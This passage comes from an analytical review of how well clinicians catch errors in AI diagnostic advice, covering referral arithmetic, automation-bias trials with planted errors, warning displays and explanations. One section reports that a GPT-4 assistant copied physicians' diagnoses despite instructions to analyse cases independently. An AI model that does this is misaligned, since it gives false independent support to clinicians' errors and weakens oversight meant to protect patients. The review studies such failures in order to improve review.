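The small effect of missing details is the more worrying result for clinical use, because a model that barely reacts when details are missing can't be relied on to ask for them. But the effect may be small simply because the removed details were not always decisive, since exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Models may also have been trained on some of the MedQA questions, though this is less likely for AMBOSS, where the pattern was similar.

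The large effect of the option to abstain is also hard to interpret. Some of the increase may come from the method, because an extra option can itself enter the set of plausible answers and can take probability away from the others. More abstention is useful only if the model abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, a 2026 study of models that grade clinical answers, makes this distinction. In the study, physicians abstained more often as questions became harder, while the pattern among models varied. The study argues that the goal is to send likely errors to a physician without giving up too many useful answers. A wrong but definite grade gives the system no signal that the case needs a physician.

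A system that abstains must also choose what to do next. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information from deferring to someone else. If a patient with stomach pain has had no blood test, the model should ask for one. If the test results are complete but the model can't interpret them, it should defer to a clinician. A benchmark that accepts only an answer or an abstention treats these as the same response. The paper also describes another benchmark, MedQAbstain, in which models often chose an answer even though they could have abstained.

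### Errors left after referral and review

In referral, abstention starts a second process with its own errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It refers 340 of the answers to a clinician and lets the rest through:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Not referred | 100 | 560 | 660 |

A careful reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 referred errors but changes 12 of the 240 referred right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 200 − 60 + 12 = 152 wrong answers. The reviewer never saw 100 of these, failed to correct 40, and introduced 12.

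A less effective reviewer corrects only 16 errors and changes the same 12 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 196 errors. The clinician has checked 340 answers to reduce the number of errors by four.

In general, let $W$ be the number of wrong answers and $R$ the number of right ones. The model refers a share $s_W$ of the wrong answers and a share $s_R$ of the right ones. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the referred errors and spoils a share $d$ of the referred right answers. The number of wrong answers left is

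$$W_{\text{left}} = W(1-s_W c) + R\,s_R\,d$$

For the careful reviewer, this gives $200(1-0.5\times0.6)+800\times0.3\times0.05=152$. For the other reviewer, $c$ is 0.16 and the result is 196. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, that is, if $W s_W c > R s_R d$. Developers can estimate $s_W$ and $s_R$ from answers with known labels, but $c$ and $d$ require experiments with clinicians, such as the randomised trial in the next section.

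Even a perfect reviewer, who corrects every referred error and introduces none, would leave $W(1-s_W)$ errors, so more training for the reviewer can't reduce the total below that number. In this test, it is 100, or about 15% of the 660 answers that no one checks.

#### Why confident errors get through

Referral selects answers with low confidence, so a wrong answer with high confidence passes as if it were right. In a system described by Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, a language model reads medical reports and estimates the probability $p$ that the patient has a particular disorder. Its certainty is

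$$2\,|p-0.5|$$

A probability of 0.60 gives a certainty of 0.20, and one of 0.97 gives 0.94. The system refers the least certain cases to a person, with reasons for and against the diagnosis, and handles the others by itself. In a pilot with 20 biomedical researchers, Strong and colleagues referred the 30 least certain predictions, about 5% of the total. If such a system gives a healthy patient a 97% chance of a disorder, it doesn't refer the case, so no reviewer sees the explanation.

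A stricter threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. On the Chinese nursing examination mentioned earlier, referring every answer with a confidence score below 8 would have caught only four of GPT-4o's 71 errors, and a higher cut-off could have meant referring most of the right answers too.

The RadLE 2.0 models that tried to answer nearly every case have the same problem more severely. If a hospital refers cases to a reviewer only when these models abstain, $s_W$ is close to zero and the reviewer's skill hardly matters. The hospital could instead refer cases based on the models' confidence ratings, but many of the errors had medium or high ratings.

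#### Changing the referral or the amount of review

The invented model has a realistic AUROC of 0.60, close to GPT-4o's on the gastroenterology questions, if the only information about its confidence is whether it refers an answer. Suppose confidence training raises this to 0.79, about the level GPT-4.1-mini reached on medical exam questions, and the model now refers 160 wrong answers and 180 right ones, which keeps the workload at 340. With the same rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones, the careful reviewer would leave 113 errors instead of 152, while the other would leave about 183 instead of 196. Better referral helps much more when the reviewer is good at finding errors.

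Another option is to review all 1,000 answers, so that someone also checks the model's confident errors. If the careful reviewer still corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, 120 errors remain, fewer than the 152 with the original referral. But this takes almost three times as many checks, and tiredness could lower the share of errors the reviewer catches. The other reviewer would correct 32 errors but spoil 40 right answers, leaving 208 errors, which is worse than no review. Reviewing every answer gives a poor reviewer more right answers to spoil.

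A hospital that uses referral also needs to check some of the answers the model did not refer, because it otherwise has no direct way to count the confident errors. In this example, a random sample of 66 of the 660 unreferred answers would contain about 10 errors, enough to show that referral was missing a serious number of them.

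## A randomised trial in which trained physicians received wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often clinicians catch a model's errors by planting some in its advice. Qazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians who received some wrong advice made considerably worse diagnoses than the others.

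### How the trial worked

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional references and GPT-4o's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. The 22 physicians randomly assigned to the control group received the recommendations unaltered. For the 22 in the error group, the researchers inserted mistakes into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

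The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify. The participants' AI training had also covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score, which covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The second outcome was the accuracy of each participant's first-choice diagnosis.

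| Outcome | Control group | Error group | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 |

Both gaps are statistically significant. They measure different things, since a physician can name the right disease and still lose reasoning points for ordering the wrong test. Both gaps grew after statistical adjustment for differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put more of the better diagnosticians in one of them.

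The first-choice percentages are scores, so they could hide a lot of half credit. Lahore University of Management Sciences lists 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for an incorrect one. But the spread of the results suggests that half credit was rare. If every diagnosis were simply right or wrong, an average of 76.1% would have a standard deviation of

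$$\sqrt{0.761 \times 0.239} = 42.6\%$$

and the reported figure is 42.5%. For the control group, the same calculation gives 29.3%, compared with a reported 28.9%. The percentages are therefore close to the share of diagnoses that were right.

### The effect on the flawed cases

The headline results combine all six cases, although the error group received wrong advice on only three. If every physician finished every case, each group made 132 diagnoses. The control group got about 119 right and the error group about 100, a raw gap of 14.4 percentage points. If all 19 extra mistakes were among the 66 diagnoses made with wrong advice, the gap on those cases was about 29 points. Under the same assumption, the gap in diagnostic reasoning scores on those cases was about 23 points.

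If the control group did equally well on both sets of three cases, the error group would have been right on about 62% of the three cases with wrong advice and 90% of the other three.

This estimate assumes that the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them. If physicians who spotted an error became suspicious of GPT-4o and rejected its correct advice on the next case, the effect on the flawed cases was smaller than 29 points. If they instead worked more carefully from then on, the effect was larger. Separate results for the flawed and unflawed cases would show whether either happened.

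The spread of the reasoning scores is a partial check. The standard deviation was 19.7 points in the control group and 30.5 in the error group. A similar drop in every score would have left the spread about the same, so the wider spread suggests that the errors greatly lowered some scores and left others unaffected. It doesn't show whether the low scores were on the flawed cases.

NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o. The planted errors could not have misled the other 30%, so the 29-point gap must come from those who consulted it. If they were otherwise similar to the rest, the gap among them on flawed cases would be about 41 points, and those shown the errors would have been right on only about half of these cases.

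The error group's 62% includes physicians who reached the right diagnosis without reading the wrong one, so it isn't directly comparable to the 60% of errors that the careful reviewer corrected in the previous section's referral example. A hospital that requires clinicians to read every output should expect a rate closer to the lower figure, if these results carry over to its staff.

### Compared with no AI

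Both groups had GPT-4o's advice. The trial therefore cannot show whether the error group did worse than it would have done without AI.

Suppose that correct advice raises accuracy on a case by $g$ points compared with no AI, and that wrong advice lowers it by $h$ points. On the flawed cases, the control group had the gain and the error group had the loss, so the gap between them is $g+h$, or about 29 points. If the model is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, the average effect of using it is

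$$(1-e)g - eh = g - e(g+h) = g - 29e$$

AI improves diagnosis only when this is above zero, which means that $e$ must be below $g/29$. The trial estimates the sum of $g$ and $h$ but not how it divides, and the division makes a great difference:

| Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | AI helps if it is wrong on fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 27 points | 7% of cases |
| 10 points | 19 points | 34% of cases |
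| 20 points | 9 points | 69% of cases |

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include a group without AI. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This difference estimates the whole expression, $g - e(g+h)$, for other physicians and cases. If GPT-4 was seldom wrong on those cases, the gain from its correct advice must also have been small.

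A randomised trial with 111 novice medical students comes closer to separating the benefit of correct AI explanations from the harm of misleading ones. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, compared both kinds with no explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

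If the same were true of physicians, most of the 29 points would be harm from wrong advice. But a trial of 111 people could have missed a small gain. Novices may also benefit less than physicians from a correct explanation, because they know less about how to use it.

### Rarer errors and real patients

A model that is wrong on half its cases would be a poor choice for a hospital. If GPT-4o's advice were wrong on 10% of cases instead, and each wrong answer reduced accuracy as much as in the trial, physicians' first-choice accuracy would be about 3 percentage points lower than if the advice were always right.

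However, each wrong answer might do more harm than in the trial, because a physician who has seen forty good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one than one who has just seen two bad ones. The trial used a single error rate, so it provides no evidence either way.

Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. The researchers could put a mistake into any case, including one that most physicians would easily diagnose correctly. A model's natural errors are probably more common in unusual or ambiguous cases, where physicians are less likely to know the answer. In those cases, fewer physicians would have a correct diagnosis that wrong advice could change, but they would also be less likely to notice the error.

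The patients were fictional, and nobody had to examine or question them. Evidence from real care is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some counter-evidence. In that trial, software did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison does not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong. A doctor who accepts a good assessment and one who reaches the same view independently may write very similar notes.

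A pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, is more worrying. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, an AI tool wrote summaries of 100 hospital admissions. Residents, doctors in specialist training, edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. The residents were working with real records and errors that nobody had planted, so a low rate of editing is weak evidence that a draft is accurate.

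### Noticing false statements

A reviewer can reach the right diagnosis without noticing that the model said something false. To test whether clinicians notice false statements, or hallucinations, researchers have to ask clinicians to find them. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that asked junior clinicians to find hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o.

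The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which gives hospitals little reason to rely on staff checking more carefully when a mistake could kill someone.

These clinicians did about as well as the weaker reviewer in the previous section's example, who corrected 16 of the 100 referred errors and barely reduced the total.

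The 15.8% and the 62% estimated from the physicians' trial measure different skills. A hallucination may be a detail that doesn't affect the diagnosis, such as an invented statistic in an otherwise sound explanation. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of trainee general practitioners, therefore classifies hallucinations by the accuracy of both the answer and the explanation. The participants in the September 2026 study were also junior, and the encounters were simulated, so experienced specialists might do better.

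Clinicians who miss an error might still protect the patient if they feel unsure and ask a colleague. The students' trial suggests that novices don't get this warning from their own doubt. After misleading explanations, their confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. This is closer to a lack of discrimination than to a lack of calibration, the term Teng and colleagues use.

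AI advice can also change a clinician's confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reading mammograms changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, and changed their classification in 9.7%. Confidence rose much more often than it fell. The study had no group that reread the images without the AI's output, so the AI may not be responsible for all of the increase.

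### When outcomes contradict the advice

Clinicians may learn to distrust a system by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

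The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

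| Experiment | Label | Patients given the drug | Mean rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients. At recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 20% without it, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the "less sensitive" group. The labels would have seemed correct to a physician who compared only the two groups' recoveries, but the difference came from how often each group received the drug.

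In the second experiment, about 70% of each group recovered regardless of treatment, so that explanation does not work. The physicians still rated the drug 20 points higher for the patients labelled highly sensitive. They had given those patients about twice as many doses, so they would have seen about twice as many recoveries after a dose. To discover that the drug was useless, they needed to compare these recoveries with those of untreated patients.

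The disease was invented, and nobody had told the physicians whether the AI system was reliable, so it was reasonable for them to follow its labels at first. Their ratings at the end are harder to justify, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes. Unlike a language model, the system was a classifier that gave no explanations.

The result matters for clinician review because hospitals may expect staff to notice over time that a model is failing. Clinicians learn least about the options they seldom choose. For example, if they always follow a model's advice to withhold a treatment, they never see whether the treatment would have worked.

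### Experience

The physicians in those two experiments averaged 13 and 11 years of experience, yet they showed the same pattern as the general public had in an earlier version of the task. Experience offered more protection in a study of mammography, where it was directly relevant to the images.

In that 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes the experiment in a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

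The two groups were less than 3 points apart when the AI's suggestions were correct, but the experienced readers were 26 points ahead when they were wrong. A hospital that assessed its reviewers only on cases the AI got right would therefore see almost no difference between novices and experts, and would not learn how either group handles AI errors.

Even the experts were wrong on more than half of the images that came with incorrect suggestions. The study is older than most of the language models now in use, and it tested suggested categories rather than written arguments.

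Routine use of AI may also weaken the skills that protect experienced clinicians. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on expert reviewers would have to make sure that they still practise without AI.

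### Training and references

All 44 physicians in the trial had completed the AI training, and both groups could use conventional references. Ashoo writes that neither the training nor the references made any difference to automation bias, but the trial could not have shown this because it had no untrained physicians and no group without references. It showed that wrong advice still substantially harmed the performance of physicians who had both. Without the training and references, the harm might have been the same or much worse.

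To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign trained and untrained physicians to right and wrong advice, then compare the gap between right and wrong advice in the two sets. This takes many more people. The preprint's 95% interval for the adjusted first-choice gap was 10.0 to 26.6 points, which implies a standard error of about 4.2. Suppose researchers ran a second trial of the same size with untrained physicians. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps would be

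$$4.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 6$$

and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 17 points. With 88 physicians, the researchers could therefore reliably detect the benefit of training only if it removed almost the whole 18-point gap. Detecting a reduction by half would take about 300.

Smaller interventions have had mixed results. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes an exercise meant to help physicians judge how far to trust an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Physicians who did the exercise were no more accurate in their diagnoses than those who did not, and still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The exercise did not warn them when they were trusting the AI too much, which may be why it failed.

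A warning did help in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people judged images of invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Those warned that it could make errors picked up less of its bias. But the participants were 175 university students, with an average age of 18, pretending to be clinicians, so they had no medical knowledge to rely on and no experience of ignoring routine warnings.

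Training may do more to help physicians use correct advice than to help them catch wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that language models may help physicians more when combined with AI training. Training could raise $g$ while leaving $h$ unchanged. Physicians would then do better on average but still follow the model when it was wrong, so a rise in average accuracy would not prove that a hospital's staff had become better at catching errors.

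References have a different limitation, because a physician has to doubt the advice before looking anything up. They are also better for checking facts than for checking reasoning. A physician can quickly look up a drug's dose, but as Ashoo points out, every source can be genuine and correctly described while the conclusion is still wrong for the patient. Finding that kind of error can take as much work as making the diagnosis without help. A warning shown with the advice could prompt a check at the right moment. Qazi, Ali and colleagues went on to test this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

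## Trials that changed how the advice was shown

Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

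In the group's earlier trial, wrong advice lowered the same kind of score by 11.6 points, so a gain of 7.6 would recover much of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. The interval around the 7.6-point gain also includes gains too small to matter much.

### How the traffic light worked

Physicians could choose whether to open the panel containing ChatGPT's advice. For the group with the warnings, the benchmark accuracy appeared at the top of the panel, to remind them that the model makes mistakes. The rating and the traffic light appeared below it.

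According to the trial's registry entry, Qazi and colleagues set the light's colour by averaging the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 in the recommendation. The light was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Averaging three models reduces the risk of relying on the advising model's own confidence.

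Here are some invented ratings for a benchmark accuracy of 85%:

| Claude | Gemini | GPT | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 40% | 75% | Red |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Orange |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model's confidence rating is very low, but the average hides this. A light based on the lowest of the three ratings would be red. The third row has the same colour as the second, although all three ratings are near the maximum. A physician would have to read the number to tell these cases apart.

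The threshold for red also compares accuracy on a set of test questions with stated confidence in one recommendation, which are different measures. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 96%, the advice in the third row would get a red light, even though neither the advice nor the ratings had changed.

### Which part of the warning helped?

The trial had only two groups, and one of them got the whole warning. The gain could therefore come from the benchmark figure, the case-by-case signal or the combination. Separating them would take four groups:

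| | No traffic light | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| No benchmark figure | Advice alone | Light only |
| Benchmark figure | Figure only | Both |

Qazi and colleagues tested two of the four cells, the top left and the bottom right. Testing all four would still not show whether the light helped because its colours were informative or because any coloured light makes people pause. A fifth group shown randomly chosen colours could distinguish these explanations.

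### When all three models are wrong

Suppose each of the three models fails to notice 30% of wrong recommendations. If they miss different ones at random, all three miss the same recommendation only $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of the time. But suppose that 20% of wrong recommendations fool every model, and that each model independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30%, but all three now miss

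$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.20$$

or about 20%. Using three models then helps much less than it seems to.

If all three models make the same error with 100% confidence, the light is green. The wrong diagnosis then gets the highest possible rating, and the physician has less reason to check it than if there were no light. The standard AI safety warning stays on the screen, but it also appears beside correct advice, so it doesn't help the physician tell the two apart. A green light should be rare, since it requires three ratings of 100%. If the models share an error at 95% confidence, the light is orange, as it would be for much of the correct advice.

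The trial was probably an easy test of the signal, because the researchers had altered the advice and the models were rating mistakes they had not made. In a hospital, ChatGPT would make the mistakes itself, and GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, might well repeat them. Claude and Gemini might also repeat them if a case is misleading or the three models learned from similar texts.

A red light was also more likely to mark wrong advice in the trial than it would be in practice. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. Then 88% of red lights are correct when half the advice is wrong, but only 44% are correct when 10% of the advice is wrong. Physicians who see that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them.

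### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations for physicians based on a 2025 experiment with 272 participants. It reports that stating an AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but giving its performance on similar past cases did.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice questions, they answered 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right. The task was not medical, and participants did not have to be clinicians.

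The AI was a conventional statistical model that was 80% accurate, so it was wrong on 8 of the 40 questions. To find out where it tended to fail, the researchers trained a second model on its right and wrong answers. This second model grouped people with similar characteristics, and the researchers calculated how often the AI was right in each group. A participant might see that the AI was right 82.5% of the time for similar people.

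| What participants saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, but the researchers recruited that group separately. The fairer comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. Similar-case accuracy improved on their results by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the gain could be due to chance. An ordinary confidence score did at least as well.

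Participants' rates of accepting the AI's predictions are more revealing. The researchers chose eight cases that the AI got wrong. In four of them, both the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were low, which was a useful warning. In the other four, both figures were misleadingly high. The next table gives the chance, calculated from the paper's statistical models, that a 37-year-old who got eight practice questions right would accept the AI's prediction. The first two groups did not see the confidence or accuracy figures.

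| What participants saw | Right prediction | Wrong, with low figures | Wrong, with high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 97% | 47% | 91% |

Seeing the AI's accuracy on similar cases helped people reject wrong predictions when the figure was low, but led them to accept more wrong predictions when it was high. These effects partly cancelled out. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the accuracy figure as well would lead a participant given eight wrong predictions and 32 right ones to reject about 0.3 more of the wrong ones and accept about 1.2 more of the right ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from greater trust in right advice.

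In the original experiment, when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw similar-case accuracy were significantly more likely to accept its prediction than people who saw the prediction alone. They accepted slightly fewer of these predictions than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results contradict Gurney and colleagues' claim in the later paper that similar-case accuracy was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

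The results suggest that in the physicians' trial, the traffic light had more effect than the benchmark figure. They also indicate what effect a green light on a wrong diagnosis might have. But predicting incomes is very different from diagnosis, and physicians rarely learn within seconds whether they were right.

A hospital would also need enough similar patients with confirmed diagnoses, and for a rare disease it may have fewer than 20. Even with 20, a model that was right on 16 could plausibly have an accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92% for such patients.

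### Explanations

An explanation might help a reviewer see why a recommendation is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 lay people each judged whether twelve photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of each person's twelve.

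Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
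| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong on a share $e$ of images, the average effect of a written explanation is

$$13.4(1-e) - 21.1e$$

which is zero when $e$ is 39%. The corresponding figures are 37% for the prediction alone, 38% for the heat map and 39% for the similar images. The explanations therefore made people follow the AI more, but made them hardly any better at telling when to follow it.

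One reason is that the explanations always supported the prediction. A separate image classifier made the prediction, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for it. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match in shape, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. The similar images also always supported the prediction, because they all had the predicted diagnosis. An accuracy figure for similar cases, by contrast, can be low, which gives users a reason to doubt the prediction.

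Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

#### Were physicians more resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of twelve skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by about 21 percentage points on average, and wrong predictions made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors.

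The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so copying every wrong prediction could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11 points. The lay people started at 70%, so theirs could have fallen much further. Physicians could also have replaced their own wrong diagnoses with the AI's wrong ones without any change in accuracy.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students to allow for its difficulty. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases the AI got right. But this measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI entirely and was right 11.5% of the time would usually see two or three cases with wrong predictions. About three times in four, that physician would get all of those cases wrong and be counted as deferential.

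Physicians who saw written explanations improved by 17.7 points, compared with about 26 for those who saw only the prediction and its confidence, although the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did make physicians' confidence more closely related to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI.

The form of the explanation may matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Such a list gives a radiologist little to check, unlike reasoning steps, which can each be compared with the image.

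### Who should go first?

A hospital could also make physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The 70 US physicians in the trial had an hour to work through up to six cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician.

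In one group, physicians entered the case and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, they first answered using conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI produced its own analysis, then summarized where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and critiqued each diagnosis. The physician could question the AI before submitting a final answer. The first group could ask for the same summary.

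| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did significantly better than with conventional resources whether they saw the AI's answer first or second, and the difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

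The 75% is the score for the first answers of the same physicians who later saw the AI's analysis. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any benefit from looking at the case again. Measuring that benefit would require a group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 made little difference. They credit the improvement to the design of the collaboration. That is plausible, but only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Their participants also had to enter every case into the AI.

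#### The AI copied the physicians

Asking the physician first was meant to produce two independent opinions, but the AI could see the physician's answers and was influenced by them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

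This makes errors harder to catch, because the AI may repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis with what looks like independent support. A simple precaution would be to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers. The AI also failed to include the summary in 10% of the cases in which the physician went first.

#### What the order did to errors

Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, so the trial provides little evidence of how well physicians reject wrong advice. The closest evidence comes from the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI probably misled some physicians in the 12, but the scores alone are not enough to tell how many. In another case, the AI claimed that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had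 a fever, and the physician noticed the mistake.

Physicians who worked with the AI also did no better than the AI alone. The AI helped the physicians on these cases, but there is no sign that the physicians improved on the AI's answers, which is a reviewer's job.

The dermatology study did include wrong predictions, and its results on deference favour letting people answer first. The share of physicians counted as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before giving a diagnosis than when they answered first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias. But the deference measure has the weakness already described, and the order made no significant difference to final accuracy among physicians or lay people.

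The two studies are compatible. If an AI is nearly always right, people who lean towards its answer will do well, as they did in Everett and colleagues' trial. Going first matters more when the AI is often wrong, and it adds little time. Physicians who went first took about 11.5 minutes per case, compared with 10.5 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Did people reject right advice too?

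In the income experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases accepted more of its right predictions, and fewer of its wrong ones when the figures were low. They were not just rejecting more advice of every kind, as a warning can make reviewers do. This is the best evidence that a display can help people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but the participants were lay people, and the benefit disappeared when the figures were misleading.

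For physicians, the traffic light is the most promising change, but the 7.6-point gain is an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. If $F$ is the change on the flawed cases and $U$ the change on the others, then

$$\frac{F+U}{2} = 7.6$$

so $F + U$ is 15.2. Different combinations would have very different effects in a hospital where the model is wrong less often:

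| Change with wrong advice | Change with right advice | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10.2 | +5.0 | +7.6 | +5.5 |
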